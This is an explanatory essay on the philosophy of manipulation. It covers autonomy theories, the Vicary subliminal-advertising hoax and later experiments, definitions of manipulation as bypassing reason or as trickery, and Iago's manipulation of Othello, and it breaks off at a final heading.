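# Manipulation, Information and Respect for People's Own Decisions

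## What it means to inform, persuade, manipulate or decide for someone

Moral philosophers distinguish ways of influencing a choice partly by how much of it they leave to the person choosing. Most hold that giving someone facts or arguments respects her power to decide, and that manipulating her fails to respect it. Many also think that deciding for her without permission offends her dignity even when she ends up better off. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation for its own sake. They usually discussed it as one of the things that can undermine consent, and one of the earliest long treatments is in a 1986 book on informed consent in medicine by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. Since then the discussion has spread to advertising, politics, public policy and online platforms.

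The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses two invented people, Irving and Tonya, in much of its argument. Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving wants her to do X. For example, Y could be a job abroad and X a job in the town where they both live.

Irving can inform Tonya by telling her something true that she did not know, that the foreign employer laid off a third of its staff last spring, and saying no more. Informing means giving someone facts relevant to her decision and leaving the decision to her. Tonya may give the layoffs a lot of weight or very little. Still, Irving chose which fact to mention, and a person can steer someone's decision by carefully choosing which true facts to share.

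He can also argue. He points out that Tonya has said for years that she wants to teach, and that only the local job involves teaching. This is rational persuasion, which means influencing someone with reasons that they can assess and reject. If Tonya finds a flaw in the argument, it fails, and Irving has no other influence over her. But someone who keeps giving Tonya good arguments after she has made clear that she does not want them is overstepping, though it would be odd to call him manipulative.

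If his arguments fail, Irving might try one of the ten other tactics the encyclopedia lists. He can make Tonya feel guilty for wanting to leave (a guilt trip), or get her to doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting). He can convince her that her friends will scorn her, or let her see that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she goes (emotional blackmail). He can also charm, exaggerate or nag. Manipulation is roughly influence like this, which misuses or evades a person's reasoning and is usually neither coercion nor rational persuasion, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

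Tonya still makes up her own mind, but Irving has tampered with what goes into her decision. The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished manipulation from coercion by saying that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This fits the guilt trip well but emotional blackmail less well, because before Irving started sulking Tonya could have gone abroad and kept him as a friend, and now she can't.

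Next, Irving threatens to send Tonya's private medical records to every employer in her field unless she signs the local contract. Coercion is getting someone to act by force, or by threats that nobody could reasonably expect her to resist. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who wrote about the line between manipulation and coercion in 1992, require incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. Tonya's reasoning may be sound throughout, since she understands what is happening and compares the two outcomes correctly before she signs.

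Finally, Irving can give up on influencing Tonya and write to both employers in her name, accepting X and declining Y. This leaves her nothing to decide. Of the bad options, only this one keeps her beliefs and desires as they were, but they no longer affect the outcome.

### Two versions of autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own values and reasoning. Philosophers agree on the standard threats to it, chiefly brainwashing and addiction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a long disagreement about what those threats do to a person. Two of the answers matter most for Tonya.

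One of them grew out of Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt separated first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. He called a second-order desire a volition when the person wants a particular desire to move her to act. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel the craving so that he can understand his patients, but be determined never to take the drug. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

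Frankfurt then imagined three addicts with the same irresistible craving:

- The unwilling addict hates the craving, fights it and loses. Because he has sided against it, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own.
- The wanton addict takes no side. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but it never occurs to him to ask whether he wants to want it.
- The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. His will is not free, since the craving would win whatever he thought of it. Yet Frankfurt says he takes the drug freely, because this is the will he wants to have.

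Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person. Gerald Dworkin built a similar structure into a theory of autonomy, and philosophers now usually discuss the two together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives the example of a smoker who enjoys lighting up but does not want to want to smoke. To the extent that he cannot change the habit, he is not autonomous with respect to smoking. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives a more general description of autonomy on this approach, as the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values critically, revise them where there is reason to, and act on those that remain.

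Suppose the guilt trip works, and Tonya takes the local job out of a guilt that she resents and wishes had no hold on her. By the endorsement test, she did not govern herself. But suppose Irving is more skillful, and Tonya comes to think her guilt is proper and is glad it moved her. Her desires now agree with each other, so she passes the test. Critics call this the problem of origins, since someone else may have produced the endorsement itself. This did not trouble Frankfurt much, because he saw no incoherence in one person being responsible, even morally responsible, for another's having a free will. Dworkin was more worried, and required that the endorsement not be a product of manipulation. That repairs the theory of autonomy, but it makes explaining manipulation as damage to autonomy circular, because the definition of autonomy now refers to manipulation.

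The rival, reasons-responsive view ties Tonya's autonomy to the world outside her mind. She governs herself only if her motives, or the mental processes behind them, respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what she is doing. The philosophers usually cited for this view are John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, Susan Wolf, and Dana Nelkin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, they argue that moral responsibility requires this responsiveness and only suggest that self-government does too.

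If Tonya is out of touch with the facts, she arguably fails to govern herself, rather than governing herself badly. The more convincing argument for this is based on what she has authorized. Suppose Irving lies and says the local job is permanent, when its funding runs out in a year. Tonya wants security above all, so she takes it. She authorized herself to take a secure job but took an insecure one, so in that sense nobody, including Tonya, authorized what she did.

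The endorsement test has trouble identifying the problem with that lie, because Tonya heartily endorses her wish for security. John Christman and Alfred Mele instead stress the reasoning process, the capacity to evaluate one's motives in light of everything else one believes and wants. But a person can exercise that capacity while reasoning from false beliefs, so this test can miss the problem too. The reasons-responsive view does identify it, but risks giving Irving an excuse. Somebody has to judge which reasons there really are, and if he is convinced that Tonya is blind to them, he can tell himself that she has no self-government for him to override. Defenders of the view can answer that self-government depends on her general ability to respond to reasons, and that one choice Irving dislikes is hardly evidence that she lacks it.

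The problem of origins is worst in cases that Irving could never bring about. In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means that a neuroscientist, a supernatural being or a programme of indoctrination rewrites all or most of a person's mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation, to distinguish it from ordinary manipulation. Some philosophers argue that its victims are not free, and that if determinism is true, nobody is, because everyone's thoughts follow from the distant past and this puts them in the same position as the victims. After a guilt trip, however, Tonya still has nearly all her earlier memories, values and powers of judgment, and she can still tell Irving to stop. Few people have explored whether ordinary manipulation does the same damage as global manipulation on a smaller scale. Until someone shows that it does, intuitions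 about global manipulation are a poor guide to how much a guilt trip affects Tonya's freedom.

### Consent, paternalism and dignity

If Tonya had asked Irving to answer the employers for her, the letters he sent in her name would have been a favour. Consent is permission that makes acceptable something that would otherwise wrong the person giving it. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, so guilt-tripping Tonya into agreeing first would not have made the letters acceptable.

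If he sent the letters because he thought she would be happier at home, he acted paternalistically. Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good.

Dignity is a person's standing as someone others must not treat merely as an object or instrument. Immanuel Kant based it on autonomy, by which he meant a rational being's capacity to give itself the moral law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every rational being has that capacity in full, whereas personal autonomy of the kind Frankfurt and Dworkin inspired comes in degrees. On Kant's view, then, Tonya keeps her full dignity on a day when she is choosing badly. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Peter Strawson described an attitude that is hard to reconcile with that standing, in which one person sees another as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Someone with this attitude can still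 talk and even negotiate with the other person, but Strawson thought he could only pretend to reason with her.

### Which influences are manipulative, and when they are wrong

Which of Irving's tactics are manipulative is a separate question from what makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong. The main accounts of what manipulation is link it to bypassing reason, to trickery or to pressure. The main explanations of why it is wrong are that it harms people, takes away their autonomy or treats them as things.

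Allen Wood has argued against defining manipulation as wrongful influence, which would settle both questions at once. If "manipulative" just means "wrongful", then calling Irving manipulative condemns him without giving a reason. Wood wants the word to describe what Irving did, so that the description can serve as a reason for condemning him.

In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein denies that manipulation has a single definition, but suggests understanding it as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This partly mixes defining manipulation with judging it, because "respect" is already partly a moral term. One of the two objections to manipulation in his *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) is that it deprives people of agency and fails to respect their autonomy, which nearly repeats the definition. His other objection,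 that manipulation displaces the choices of the people whose lives are directly at stake, depends less on the definition.

People who agree that manipulation is wrong can mean different things by "wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case in which Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, an FBI interrogator, could manipulate her into revealing where it is. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, Irving must not do it, however many people would die. Few philosophers accept this view, which is as unattractively rigid as Kant's position that lying is always wrong. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, it always counts morally against what Irving does, but the lives he saves can outweigh it. If it is only presumptively wrong (usually called "prima facie" wrong), the bomb cancels the presumption, and nothing counts morally against manipulating her.

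Irving is allowed to go ahead whether manipulation is pro tanto wrong or presumptively wrong, but the two views differ if he learns that a frank conversation would work just as well. On the pro tanto view, he now has a moral reason to have the conversation instead, whereas on the presumptive view he has no such reason, because the presumption against manipulation has lapsed.

Marcia Baron defends a view that combines the two. She holds that the presumption lapses completely in some settings, such as when a play works on its audience's feelings or a footballer feints. Everywhere else, manipulation is pro tanto wrong, though other considerations may outweigh that wrong. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, rejects even the presumption and calls manipulation "not even typically bad". His concept of manipulation includes the small non-rational things people do to calm someone's insecurities or smooth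 over an awkward moment, and he thinks human relations depend on them. Much of this disagreement is about how broadly to define manipulation. A general presumption against it looks silly on a definition as broad as Cohen's, but about right on one built around guilt trips and gaslighting.

The simplest definition of manipulation is also too broad. Manipulation seems to lie between rational persuasion and coercion, and this definition counts everything in between. Suppose a man who normally wears old jumpers puts on a good suit for a job interview to make an impression. He has offered no argument and made no threat, and one morning in a suit gives the panel almost no rational basis for conclusions about what he is usually like. By this definition he has manipulated the panel, and if manipulation is always wrong, he has wronged them. The same is true of the designer of a gruesome anti-smoking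 poster that tells smokers nothing new, and of a parent who asks a child to imagine being on the receiving end of what she just did to her brother.

Claiming only that manipulation is pro tanto wrong does not help much. There would still be a moral reason against the suit, and the candidate ought to regret that he could not rely on argument alone. Another option is to keep the wide definition but make it morally neutral. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues do something like this when they use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influence. This is coherent, but someone still has to say which manipulation wrongs people, which was the original problem.

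One could instead shrink the middle ground by counting some appeals to feeling as rational persuasion, but it is hard to know which ones. At its best, the poster makes a smoker as afraid as the danger warrants. Irving dwells on how lonely life abroad can be until Tonya can think of nothing else and is far more afraid than the facts support. Neither appeal is an argument or a threat, so a definition based only on how far an influence is from arguments and threats can't distinguish the poster from what Irving does.

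## Subliminal advertising and the idea that manipulation bypasses reason

The anti-smoking poster can also be distinguished from Irving's scaremongering by how each affects its audience's reasoning. Philosophers sometimes say that manipulation bypasses reason. A common illustration is subliminal advertising, which uses messages too brief or faint to notice consciously and owes most of its fame to a hoax.

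### Vicary's claim and the later experiments

In September 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary held a press conference about a test he said he had run for six weeks that summer. He said he had flashed the slogans "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds during showings of the film *Picnic* at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. Each flash lasted three milliseconds according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, and a third of a millisecond according to Live Science's *Does subliminal messaging really work?* Vicary said that nobody could read the words, but that sales of Coca-Cola rose by 18 percent and sales of popcorn by about 58 percent.

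People were furious. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, wrote that subliminal campaigns were meant to break into the "deepest and most private parts of the human mind". Britain, Australia and the American National Association of Broadcasters all banned the technique before anyone had shown that it worked.

Vicary's experiment probably didn't increase sales. The president of Psychological Corporation, a company that made psychological tests, challenged him to repeat it, and he could not reproduce the increase in sales. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night programme, and telephone calls did not increase. Roughly 500 viewers wrote in to guess the message, and none guessed right. Almost half said that the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn. The manager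 of the Fort Lee cinema later said that no test had taken place there. In 1962 Vicary admitted that the study was "a gimmick" and that he had collected too little data for it to mean anything.

People still believed in hidden messages after the confession, and by the 1980s companies were selling self-help cassettes with subliminal advice under the music. In 1991 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues gave 237 people tapes meant to improve either memory or self-confidence, and secretly swapped the labels on half of the tapes. After five weeks of daily listening, neither kind of tape had a measurable effect. But people who thought they had the memory tape believed their memory had improved, and those who thought they had the confidence tape felt more confident.

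The best-known positive result came in 2006, when Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus tested the more modest idea that a hidden brand name might sway people who already wanted a drink, as long as the brand was not one they always bought. Volunteers did a visual task on a computer while the words "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, appeared 25 times for 23 milliseconds each. A control group was shown the nonsense string "Npeic Tol" instead. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water. In a second experiment, the researchers also gave half the volunteers something salty to make them thirsty. Among thirsty people, more than 80 percent of those shown the brand name chose the iced tea, compared with 30 percent of those who were not.

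Karremans and his colleagues concluded that the flashes worked only on thirsty people. But Scientific American reports that among people who weren't thirsty, the share choosing iced tea rose from 20 percent without the brand name to about half with it. The groups may have been too small for this large difference to be statistically significant, but in that case the experiment is weak evidence that the flashes don't affect people who aren't thirsty.

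The flashes may also have been visible to some participants. Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain* that some people can detect words shown for only 17 milliseconds. Karremans's team had checked visibility on a separate group of volunteers. Bermeitinger's team therefore ran their own version with 64 students and a 10-millisecond flash. While the students played a computer game, the logo of one of two invented brands of dextrose pill flashed repeatedly on the screen. During breaks, they could take pills of either brand from separate bowls. Afterwards, every student took a test of whether they could pick out the logo. Only the tired students ate more of the brand whose logo had flashed, which matches the earlier finding about thirst.

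These effects may not last long enough to be much use to an advertiser. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found that hidden brand names influenced what thirsty people chose in a simulated shop, but the effect vanished when 15 minutes passed between the flashes and the choice. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, found effects five seconds after a logo appeared for 17 milliseconds, a long delay by the standards of this research. But they measured how fast people recognised a word on a screen, and after five seconds people were only about 26 milliseconds faster, and only for brand names.

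Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* describes two attempts to reproduce the thirst finding. The first, with 230 people, gave some hints of an effect. The second tested 146 very thirsty people, who should have been the easiest to influence, and found no effect. This is a conference poster rather than a full paper, so it doesn't settle the matter. Still, the evidence supports at most a brief influence on people who already want that kind of product, and quite possibly even that is not real.

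### Why the imagined version is such a clear case

Philosophers can still use the example by supposing that the technique works. They might imagine a woman watching *Picnic* who is not thirsty and gave up fizzy drinks last year. The slogan flashes, and a minute later she buys a Coke in the foyer. She never saw a claim she could doubt or an offer she could turn down. Her reasons for avoiding Coke are as good as before, but they could not affect what she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a case like this as intuitively clear manipulation, but notes that popular accounts of subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning wildly exaggerate how well they work.

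The thirsty volunteer who picks iced tea, by contrast, already wanted a drink. In a follow-up study, the flashes worked only on people who already liked Lipton Ice but did not drink it regularly. Her choice came mostly from her own thirst and tastes. She is more like someone who smells coffee outside a bakery and finds that she wants a cup, a comparison that Scientific American also makes.

So the example is clear only when the influence is total, and in most manipulation it is far from total. To turn "bypassing reason" into a general definition, philosophers have to say how much of a person's reasoning an influence must avoid.

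### Influence with no deliberation at all

On the strictest reading, an influence bypasses reason if it works through a mechanism that can produce behaviour without deliberation. The imagined Coke message qualifies, and so would perfect hypnosis. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a related kind of influence, motive manipulation, which works by engaging motives that a person is not conscious of. He distinguishes these from her concerns, which are the things she consciously favours. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

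Almost no ordinary manipulation completely bypasses reason. When Irving guilt-trips Tonya, she thinks about whether she is letting people down and weighs that against the job abroad. When he threatens to withdraw his friendship, the tactic works only if she understands the threat and cares about losing him as a friend. None of the ten tactics in the encyclopedia's list completely bypasses her deliberation. A definition that requires this would exclude all ten, so it would not match what people usually mean by manipulation.

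Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives a case in which the manipulator needs his targets to reason. Jones, a US presidential candidate, cannot win without religious conservatives, so he regularly invokes Scripture when he argues for his platform. Privately, he is very skeptical that God exists or that Scripture is true. If these voters choose him largely because of the religious language, he has plausibly manipulated them.

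Yet the voters did plenty of reasoning. They heard the biblical references, inferred that Jones was like them in a way that mattered, and took this as a reason to vote for him. That was a sensible conclusion given what they believed and valued. Jones was counting on them to make this inference. If he had thought them unable to make it, he would have had no reason to quote the Bible.

Deceiving people about oneself to win their support is a very ordinary way of manipulating them, so it would be strange for a definition of manipulation to leave out Jones's case on the grounds that deception is a separate topic. Gorin considers a better reply to the case, that Jones subverts the voters' reasoning without bypassing it, because they would probably choose differently if they knew more. That may be true, but it replaces the idea that manipulation bypasses reason with the idea that manipulation makes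 reasoning go wrong, which is how Iago manipulates Othello.

### Influence hidden from its target

On a less demanding version of this view, manipulation only has to bypass a person's conscious awareness. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave the idea its most influential form in 2019, when they wrote that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of".

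This definition covers the Coke message but doesn't require anything so exotic. Gaslighting and misdirection usually work only while the target fails to recognise them. The definition also explains why manipulation would damage autonomy. If governing oneself involves examining one's own motives, as Frankfurt and Dworkin thought in different ways, then hidden influence interferes with it, because a person can't examine an influence she never notices. Subliminal research offers a little experimental support for this. A 2013 study by Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues suggests that a warning can protect people against hidden brand messages, although the British Psychological Society cautioned that nobody knows how long the protection lasts or how well it carries over to real shopping.

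It is less clear what has to be hidden. In one experiment, a British supermarket played French accordion music on some days and German brass bands on others, next to a display of French and German wines at the same prices. Shoppers bought more French wine on the French days and more German wine on the German days, and very few could later say whether they had heard any music. The music was perfectly audible, so shoppers could easily have noticed it, but they could not easily have noticed its effect on them. If a hidden effect is enough, the definition covers a great deal, since people rarely know how much a friend's enthusiasm or a pleasant voice has swayed them. It covers little in a shop beyond subliminal flashes if the stimulus itself must be hidden.

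Requiring an intention excludes some influences that bypass reason but don't seem manipulative. In another study, 36 percent of students in a room that smelled faintly of citrus cleaner listed cleaning among their plans for the next few days, compared with 11 percent in an unscented room. The students in the scented room did not report noticing a smell. If the smell came from a caretaker who had just mopped the floor, hardly anyone would say that he had manipulated them. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, note that philosophers almost always treat manipulation as intentional. They cite Marcia Baron's example of someone apologising for having manipulated a friend without meaning to or realising it. Baron thinks the apology sounds odd because people don't manipulate others by accident. Kate Manne disagrees, arguing that manipulation can be unwitting. But even if Baron is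 right, the supermarket manager who picks music to sell French wine is a borderline case.

The more serious problem is that the definition leaves out manipulation that everybody can see. A teenager who asks for a new phone at breakfast, in the car and at bedtime is not hiding anything, and her parents know how the asking affects them. Guilt trips and peer pressure are also easy to notice, and Irving's sulking would not work unless Tonya noticed it.

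Some defenders reply that the influence can be open as long as the intention behind it is hidden. Radim Belohrad argues that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real ones. This could explain why hiding matters even when the target knows that someone is trying to influence her, since she may not think to resist if she misjudges what that person wants. Belohrad's account fits Jones quite well. Voters know that he wants their votes, but he presents himself as a fellow believer when he doesn't share their faith.

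It does not help with the teenager, who says that she wants a phone, or with a group of adolescents pressing a friend to smoke, since he knows what they want him to do. Gregory Whitfield weakens the requirement further, saying that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. A guilt-tripper can often deny his intention. If Tonya accuses Irving of trying to make her stay, he can say that he was only telling her how he felt. But the nagging teenager has no such excuse, and her nagging would still be manipulative if she announced at the start that she planned to keep asking until her parents gave in. Many manipulators find deniability useful, but it does not seem to be what makes them manipulators.

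### Non-rational influence on deliberation

A definition based on Raz's remark about perverting the way a person reaches decisions counts nagging as manipulation. Under this definition, a person is manipulated when someone introduces a non-rational influence into her deliberation, even if she knows exactly what is happening to her. The parents' weariness after the fortieth request influences their decision, though it is not a reason to think that their daughter needs a phone. Guilt that Tonya has no cause to feel works in the same way.

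But this version has the same counterexamples as the simplest definition of manipulation. Under it, the anti-smoking poster and the parent's appeal to a child's empathy count as manipulation, along with campaigns that show pictures of crashes to discourage texting while driving.

Raz's word, "perverts", is stronger than this. A follower of Raz could say that the poster improves the deliberation of a smoker who had been treating lung cancer as an abstraction, whereas the guilt trip makes Tonya's deliberation worse. But then we can't apply the definition without knowing which influences make deliberation worse, and we can't learn that from the phrase "non-rational".

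Some manipulation may also work through rational influence alone. In another of Gorin's cases, Jacques has concluded after long reflection that life without God is meaningless and that a meaningless life is not worth continuing. He believes in God, so he goes on living. His cousin James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques considers them carefully, accepts them and kills himself, as James intended.

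James gave Jacques arguments, and Jacques assessed them with a clear head. James did not frighten him or exploit a bias in his thinking. Gorin concludes that one can manipulate someone while offering only good reasons or sound arguments. This is harder to accept than his point about Jones. What James does is monstrous, but we can explain that by his attempt to bring about a man's death for money, without saying that he manipulated him. Anyone who shares Gorin's intuition will have to give up every version of the bypassing account. Even without that intuition, one can reject the strictest version because of Jones and the hidden-influence version because of the nagging teenager.

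### Ordinary advertising

Hardly any advertising is subliminal, but critics have accused visible advertising of something similar. In 1958, the year after Vicary's press conference, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". He compared the consumer to a man beset by demons who give him a passion for silk shirts one day and for chamber pots or orange squash the next.

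Philosophers took up the charge of manipulation in the 1980s, mostly against advertising that conveys little or no information. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp each argued that such advertising can be manipulative, while Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience or undermines their autonomy. In 1997 Michael Phillips assembled a large body of empirical research and concluded that some advertising is manipulative, but that critics vastly overestimate its power over consumers.

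Beauchamp and Crisp say that non-informational advertising can manipulate people, while Arrington's claim is about how often it actually does, so they could all be right. Galbraith and Phillips do disagree, because Galbraith's comparison of advertisers to demons would be much weaker if advertising regularly failed to sell products.

Evidence about advertising's power settles only part of the matter, though. If Irving's guilt trip fails and Tonya goes abroad, he still tried to manipulate her. Similarly, a company can design a manipulative advertisement that nobody responds to. Phillips's evidence better answers the charge that advertisers have taken control of what people want. That charge also made Vicary's story so alarming, and there too the critics were quick to believe in a power that nobody had demonstrated.

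Whether an ordinary advertisement counts as manipulation also depends on which version of bypassing one accepts. The Marlboro cigarette campaign linked smoking to a vigorous cowboy. People who saw it could still think about whether to smoke, so it did not shut out deliberation. They knew it was an advertisement meant to sell cigarettes, so neither the message nor the intention was hidden, though many may not have noticed how the association affected them. But the campaign was clearly a non-rational influence, because a healthy man on a horse is no reason to buy a product that causes lung cancer. People who disagree about whether the campaign was manipulative may therefore agree about everything that happened in the viewer's mind.

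Advertising that gives accurate information looks much safer, and critics have mostly left it alone. A notice that a shop is selling kettles at half price gives people a reason to buy one and leaves them to decide whether they need a kettle. But they can only weigh that reason because they can read the notice, and its being true would not be enough otherwise. If Vicary had flashed "Popcorn half price tonight" for three milliseconds, and it had worked as he claimed, the message would have been true and useful, but the audience would have had no chance to think about it.

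Even then, the seller chooses which facts the shopper reads. Suppose a seller truthfully advertises in large letters that a breakfast cereal contains no fat, but does not mention that it is one-third sugar. The shopper can reason faultlessly from what she has read and still buy something she was trying to avoid. None of the versions of bypassing deals easily with this case. She deliberated, and the fact about fat was relevant. The hidden-influence version comes closest, since the seller has kept something from her, but every advertisement leaves out nearly everything, and a definition that counted all omissions as manipulation would include the kettle notice as well. Much depends on what she can reasonably expect. Most adults know that an advertisement is one-sided, and can turn the packet over to look for the sugar. They are less likely to check if the same selection of facts comes from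 someone they take to be on their side, such as a friend whom the cereal company is secretly paying.

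## Iago and Othello: trickery, misleading truths and open pressure

In William Shakespeare's tragedy *Othello*, the general Othello makes a mistake of this kind about his ensign, Iago. He thinks Iago is an honest man who is looking out for him, but Iago hates him, partly because Othello made another officer, Michael Cassio, his lieutenant instead. Othello has just married Desdemona, who loves him and has done nothing wrong. In one long scene Iago convinces him that she is sleeping with Cassio, and by the end of the play Othello has killed her. Hardly anyone doubts that Iago manipulates Othello, even though Othello is thinking hard the whole time.

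### How Iago works on Othello

Iago starts with a hint. He and Othello come in just as Cassio is leaving Desdemona, and Iago mutters, "Ha! I like not that." When Othello asks what he means, Iago says it was nothing, then adds that he can't believe Cassio would sneak away looking so guilty. Cassio did leave in a hurry, because he had lost his post after a drunken fight and was too ashamed to face Othello. Othello doesn't believe anything new about his wife yet, but he is paying attention to an exit he would otherwise have forgotten.

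Iago then asks whether Cassio knew about the courtship. Othello says Cassio did, and often carried messages between the couple. Iago replies only "Indeed!" Othello has always known this and thought it harmless, but now it looks to him like an opportunity for an affair.

Iago then pretends to be reluctant to speak. He won't say what he is thinking, admits that his suspicions are often wrong, and warns Othello against jealousy before Othello has shown any. Othello concludes that Iago knows much more than he is willing to tell, which is false. The reluctance also makes the suspicion more credible, since a man who wanted to slander Cassio would presumably be eager to talk. The warning gets Othello to imagine having a reason to be jealous.

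Iago offers nothing like evidence until after this. He reminds Othello that Desdemona deceived her father when she married, which is true. He also suggests watching whether she pleads hard for Cassio to get his post back. Iago knows that she will, because he told Cassio to ask for her help. From then on, every kind word she says for Cassio makes Othello more suspicious.

Othello demands visible proof, so Iago uses a handkerchief that was Othello's first gift to Desdemona. She has dropped it, and her attendant Emilia, Iago's wife, has picked it up and given it to Iago. He falsely tells Othello that he saw Cassio wipe his beard with it, and leaves it in Cassio's room. Desdemona can't produce the handkerchief when Othello asks for it, and later he sees another woman throw it back at Cassio. By then he is so angry that nothing Desdemona says in her defence makes any difference.

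Iago told Othello almost no outright lies about Desdemona or Cassio before Othello asked for proof. A theory of manipulation therefore has to explain what Iago was doing in the first half of the scene as well as the second.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle began *Manipulative Actions* (1996) by pointing out that people who would never assault or rob anyone often manipulate their friends and relatives. He compared the manipulator to someone adjusting three levers in another person's mind, one each for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation and draw her attention to what matters most in it. On this view, manipulating someone means trying to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from the settings that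 the manipulator himself thinks are right for her.

On what philosophers call the trickery account, a deceiver tricks people into false beliefs, whereas a manipulator can trick them into any faulty state of mind, including a misplaced emotion or a bad pattern of attention. Iago gives Othello a false belief about Desdemona, makes him jealous without cause, and leaves him wanting to kill someone he should cherish. He also fixes Othello's attention on how warmly Desdemona speaks of Cassio, when Othello would do better to wonder why Iago is so interested.

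Noggle's account can also distinguish the anti-smoking poster from Irving's talk of loneliness abroad. Anne Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, quotes his example of someone who describes starving children in Rwanda vividly enough to make a listener as sad as their suffering deserves. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling. The poster can count as counselling too, but Irving's talk does not, because he wants Tonya to be more afraid than he himself thinks reasonable.

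Claudia Mills had given a narrower version in 1995, in which a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. This fits Iago's use of the handkerchief, but some manipulators offer no reasons. Barnhill's example is a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make buyers keener. She hasn't told anyone that the smell is a reason to buy, but the buyers end up wanting the house more than they have reason to, so on Noggle's account she has manipulated them. A bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window has not manipulated its customers, because a delicious smell is an acceptable motive for buying a cookie.

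Barnhill thinks Noggle was nearly right but counted too much as manipulation. In one of her invented cases, an adviser tells a president that decisions which look tough, such as invading a country, will help him win re-election. The adviser knows that the president is far too selfish in finding this persuasive, but Barnhill sees only advice here. She therefore adds that the target must fall short in a way that typically goes against the target's own interest, or probably does in the circumstances. The word "typically" matters because manipulation can benefit people. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine leaves him better off, but she has still manipulated him, because letting flirtation settle medical questions is not usually in anyone's interest.

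This correction doesn't easily fit the case of a salesman who inflames a customer's greed. Doing so seems manipulative, even though greed is an excess of self-interest. Barnhill could reply that such greed usually costs the customer money.

She and Noggle also disagree about simple lies. He counts lying as manipulation, while she excludes it, along with drugging and intimidating people, but admits she has no principled way of doing so. Cohen (2025) gives a case that supports her in *An Elusive Concept*, the first chapter of his book on manipulation. A stranger asks grumpy Smith whether a street leads to the market. Smith knows it does, but he wants to avoid a conversation, so he says "No clue!" He gives the stranger a false belief but has no interest in how the stranger thinks or what the stranger will do next. If Barnhill and Cohen are right, the lie about Cassio's beard would not have been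 manipulation on its own, but it became part of Iago's manipulation because he had spent an hour preparing Othello to hear it.

Another dispute is about which standard determines whether a state of mind is faulty. Noggle and Mills use the influencer's own standards. Jason Hanna argued in 2015 that the belief or emotion must actually be faulty, and Sunstein has taken a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill finds ordinary usage inconsistent on this point.

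Suppose Iago had sincerely believed in the affair and told Othello out of loyalty. Othello's jealousy would have been just as mistaken, but Iago would not have been a manipulator. Similarly, someone who repeats a falsehood he believes is not lying. Now suppose Desdemona really was unfaithful and Iago didn't know. He would have planted the same handkerchief for the same purpose, and it would be strange if he didn't count as a manipulator just because the affair happened to be real. Hanna's side could reply that Othello's belief would still have been faulty, because it rested on fake evidence.

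Both examples favour Noggle's standard, but under it a sincere fanatic doesn't count as manipulative. In one of Barnhill's cases a father, Mike, talks his daughter out of a holiday in Brazil by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Barnhill says this is a guilt trip only if Mike thinks the guilt is excessive. A father who sincerely believed that daughters should feel crushing guilt whenever they leave home could do the same thing without manipulating anyone, though his daughter might reasonably think she had been manipulated. Noggle's standard seems right for judging whether someone is being dishonest, and Hanna's for judging what has happened to the person influenced.

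### Saying only what is true

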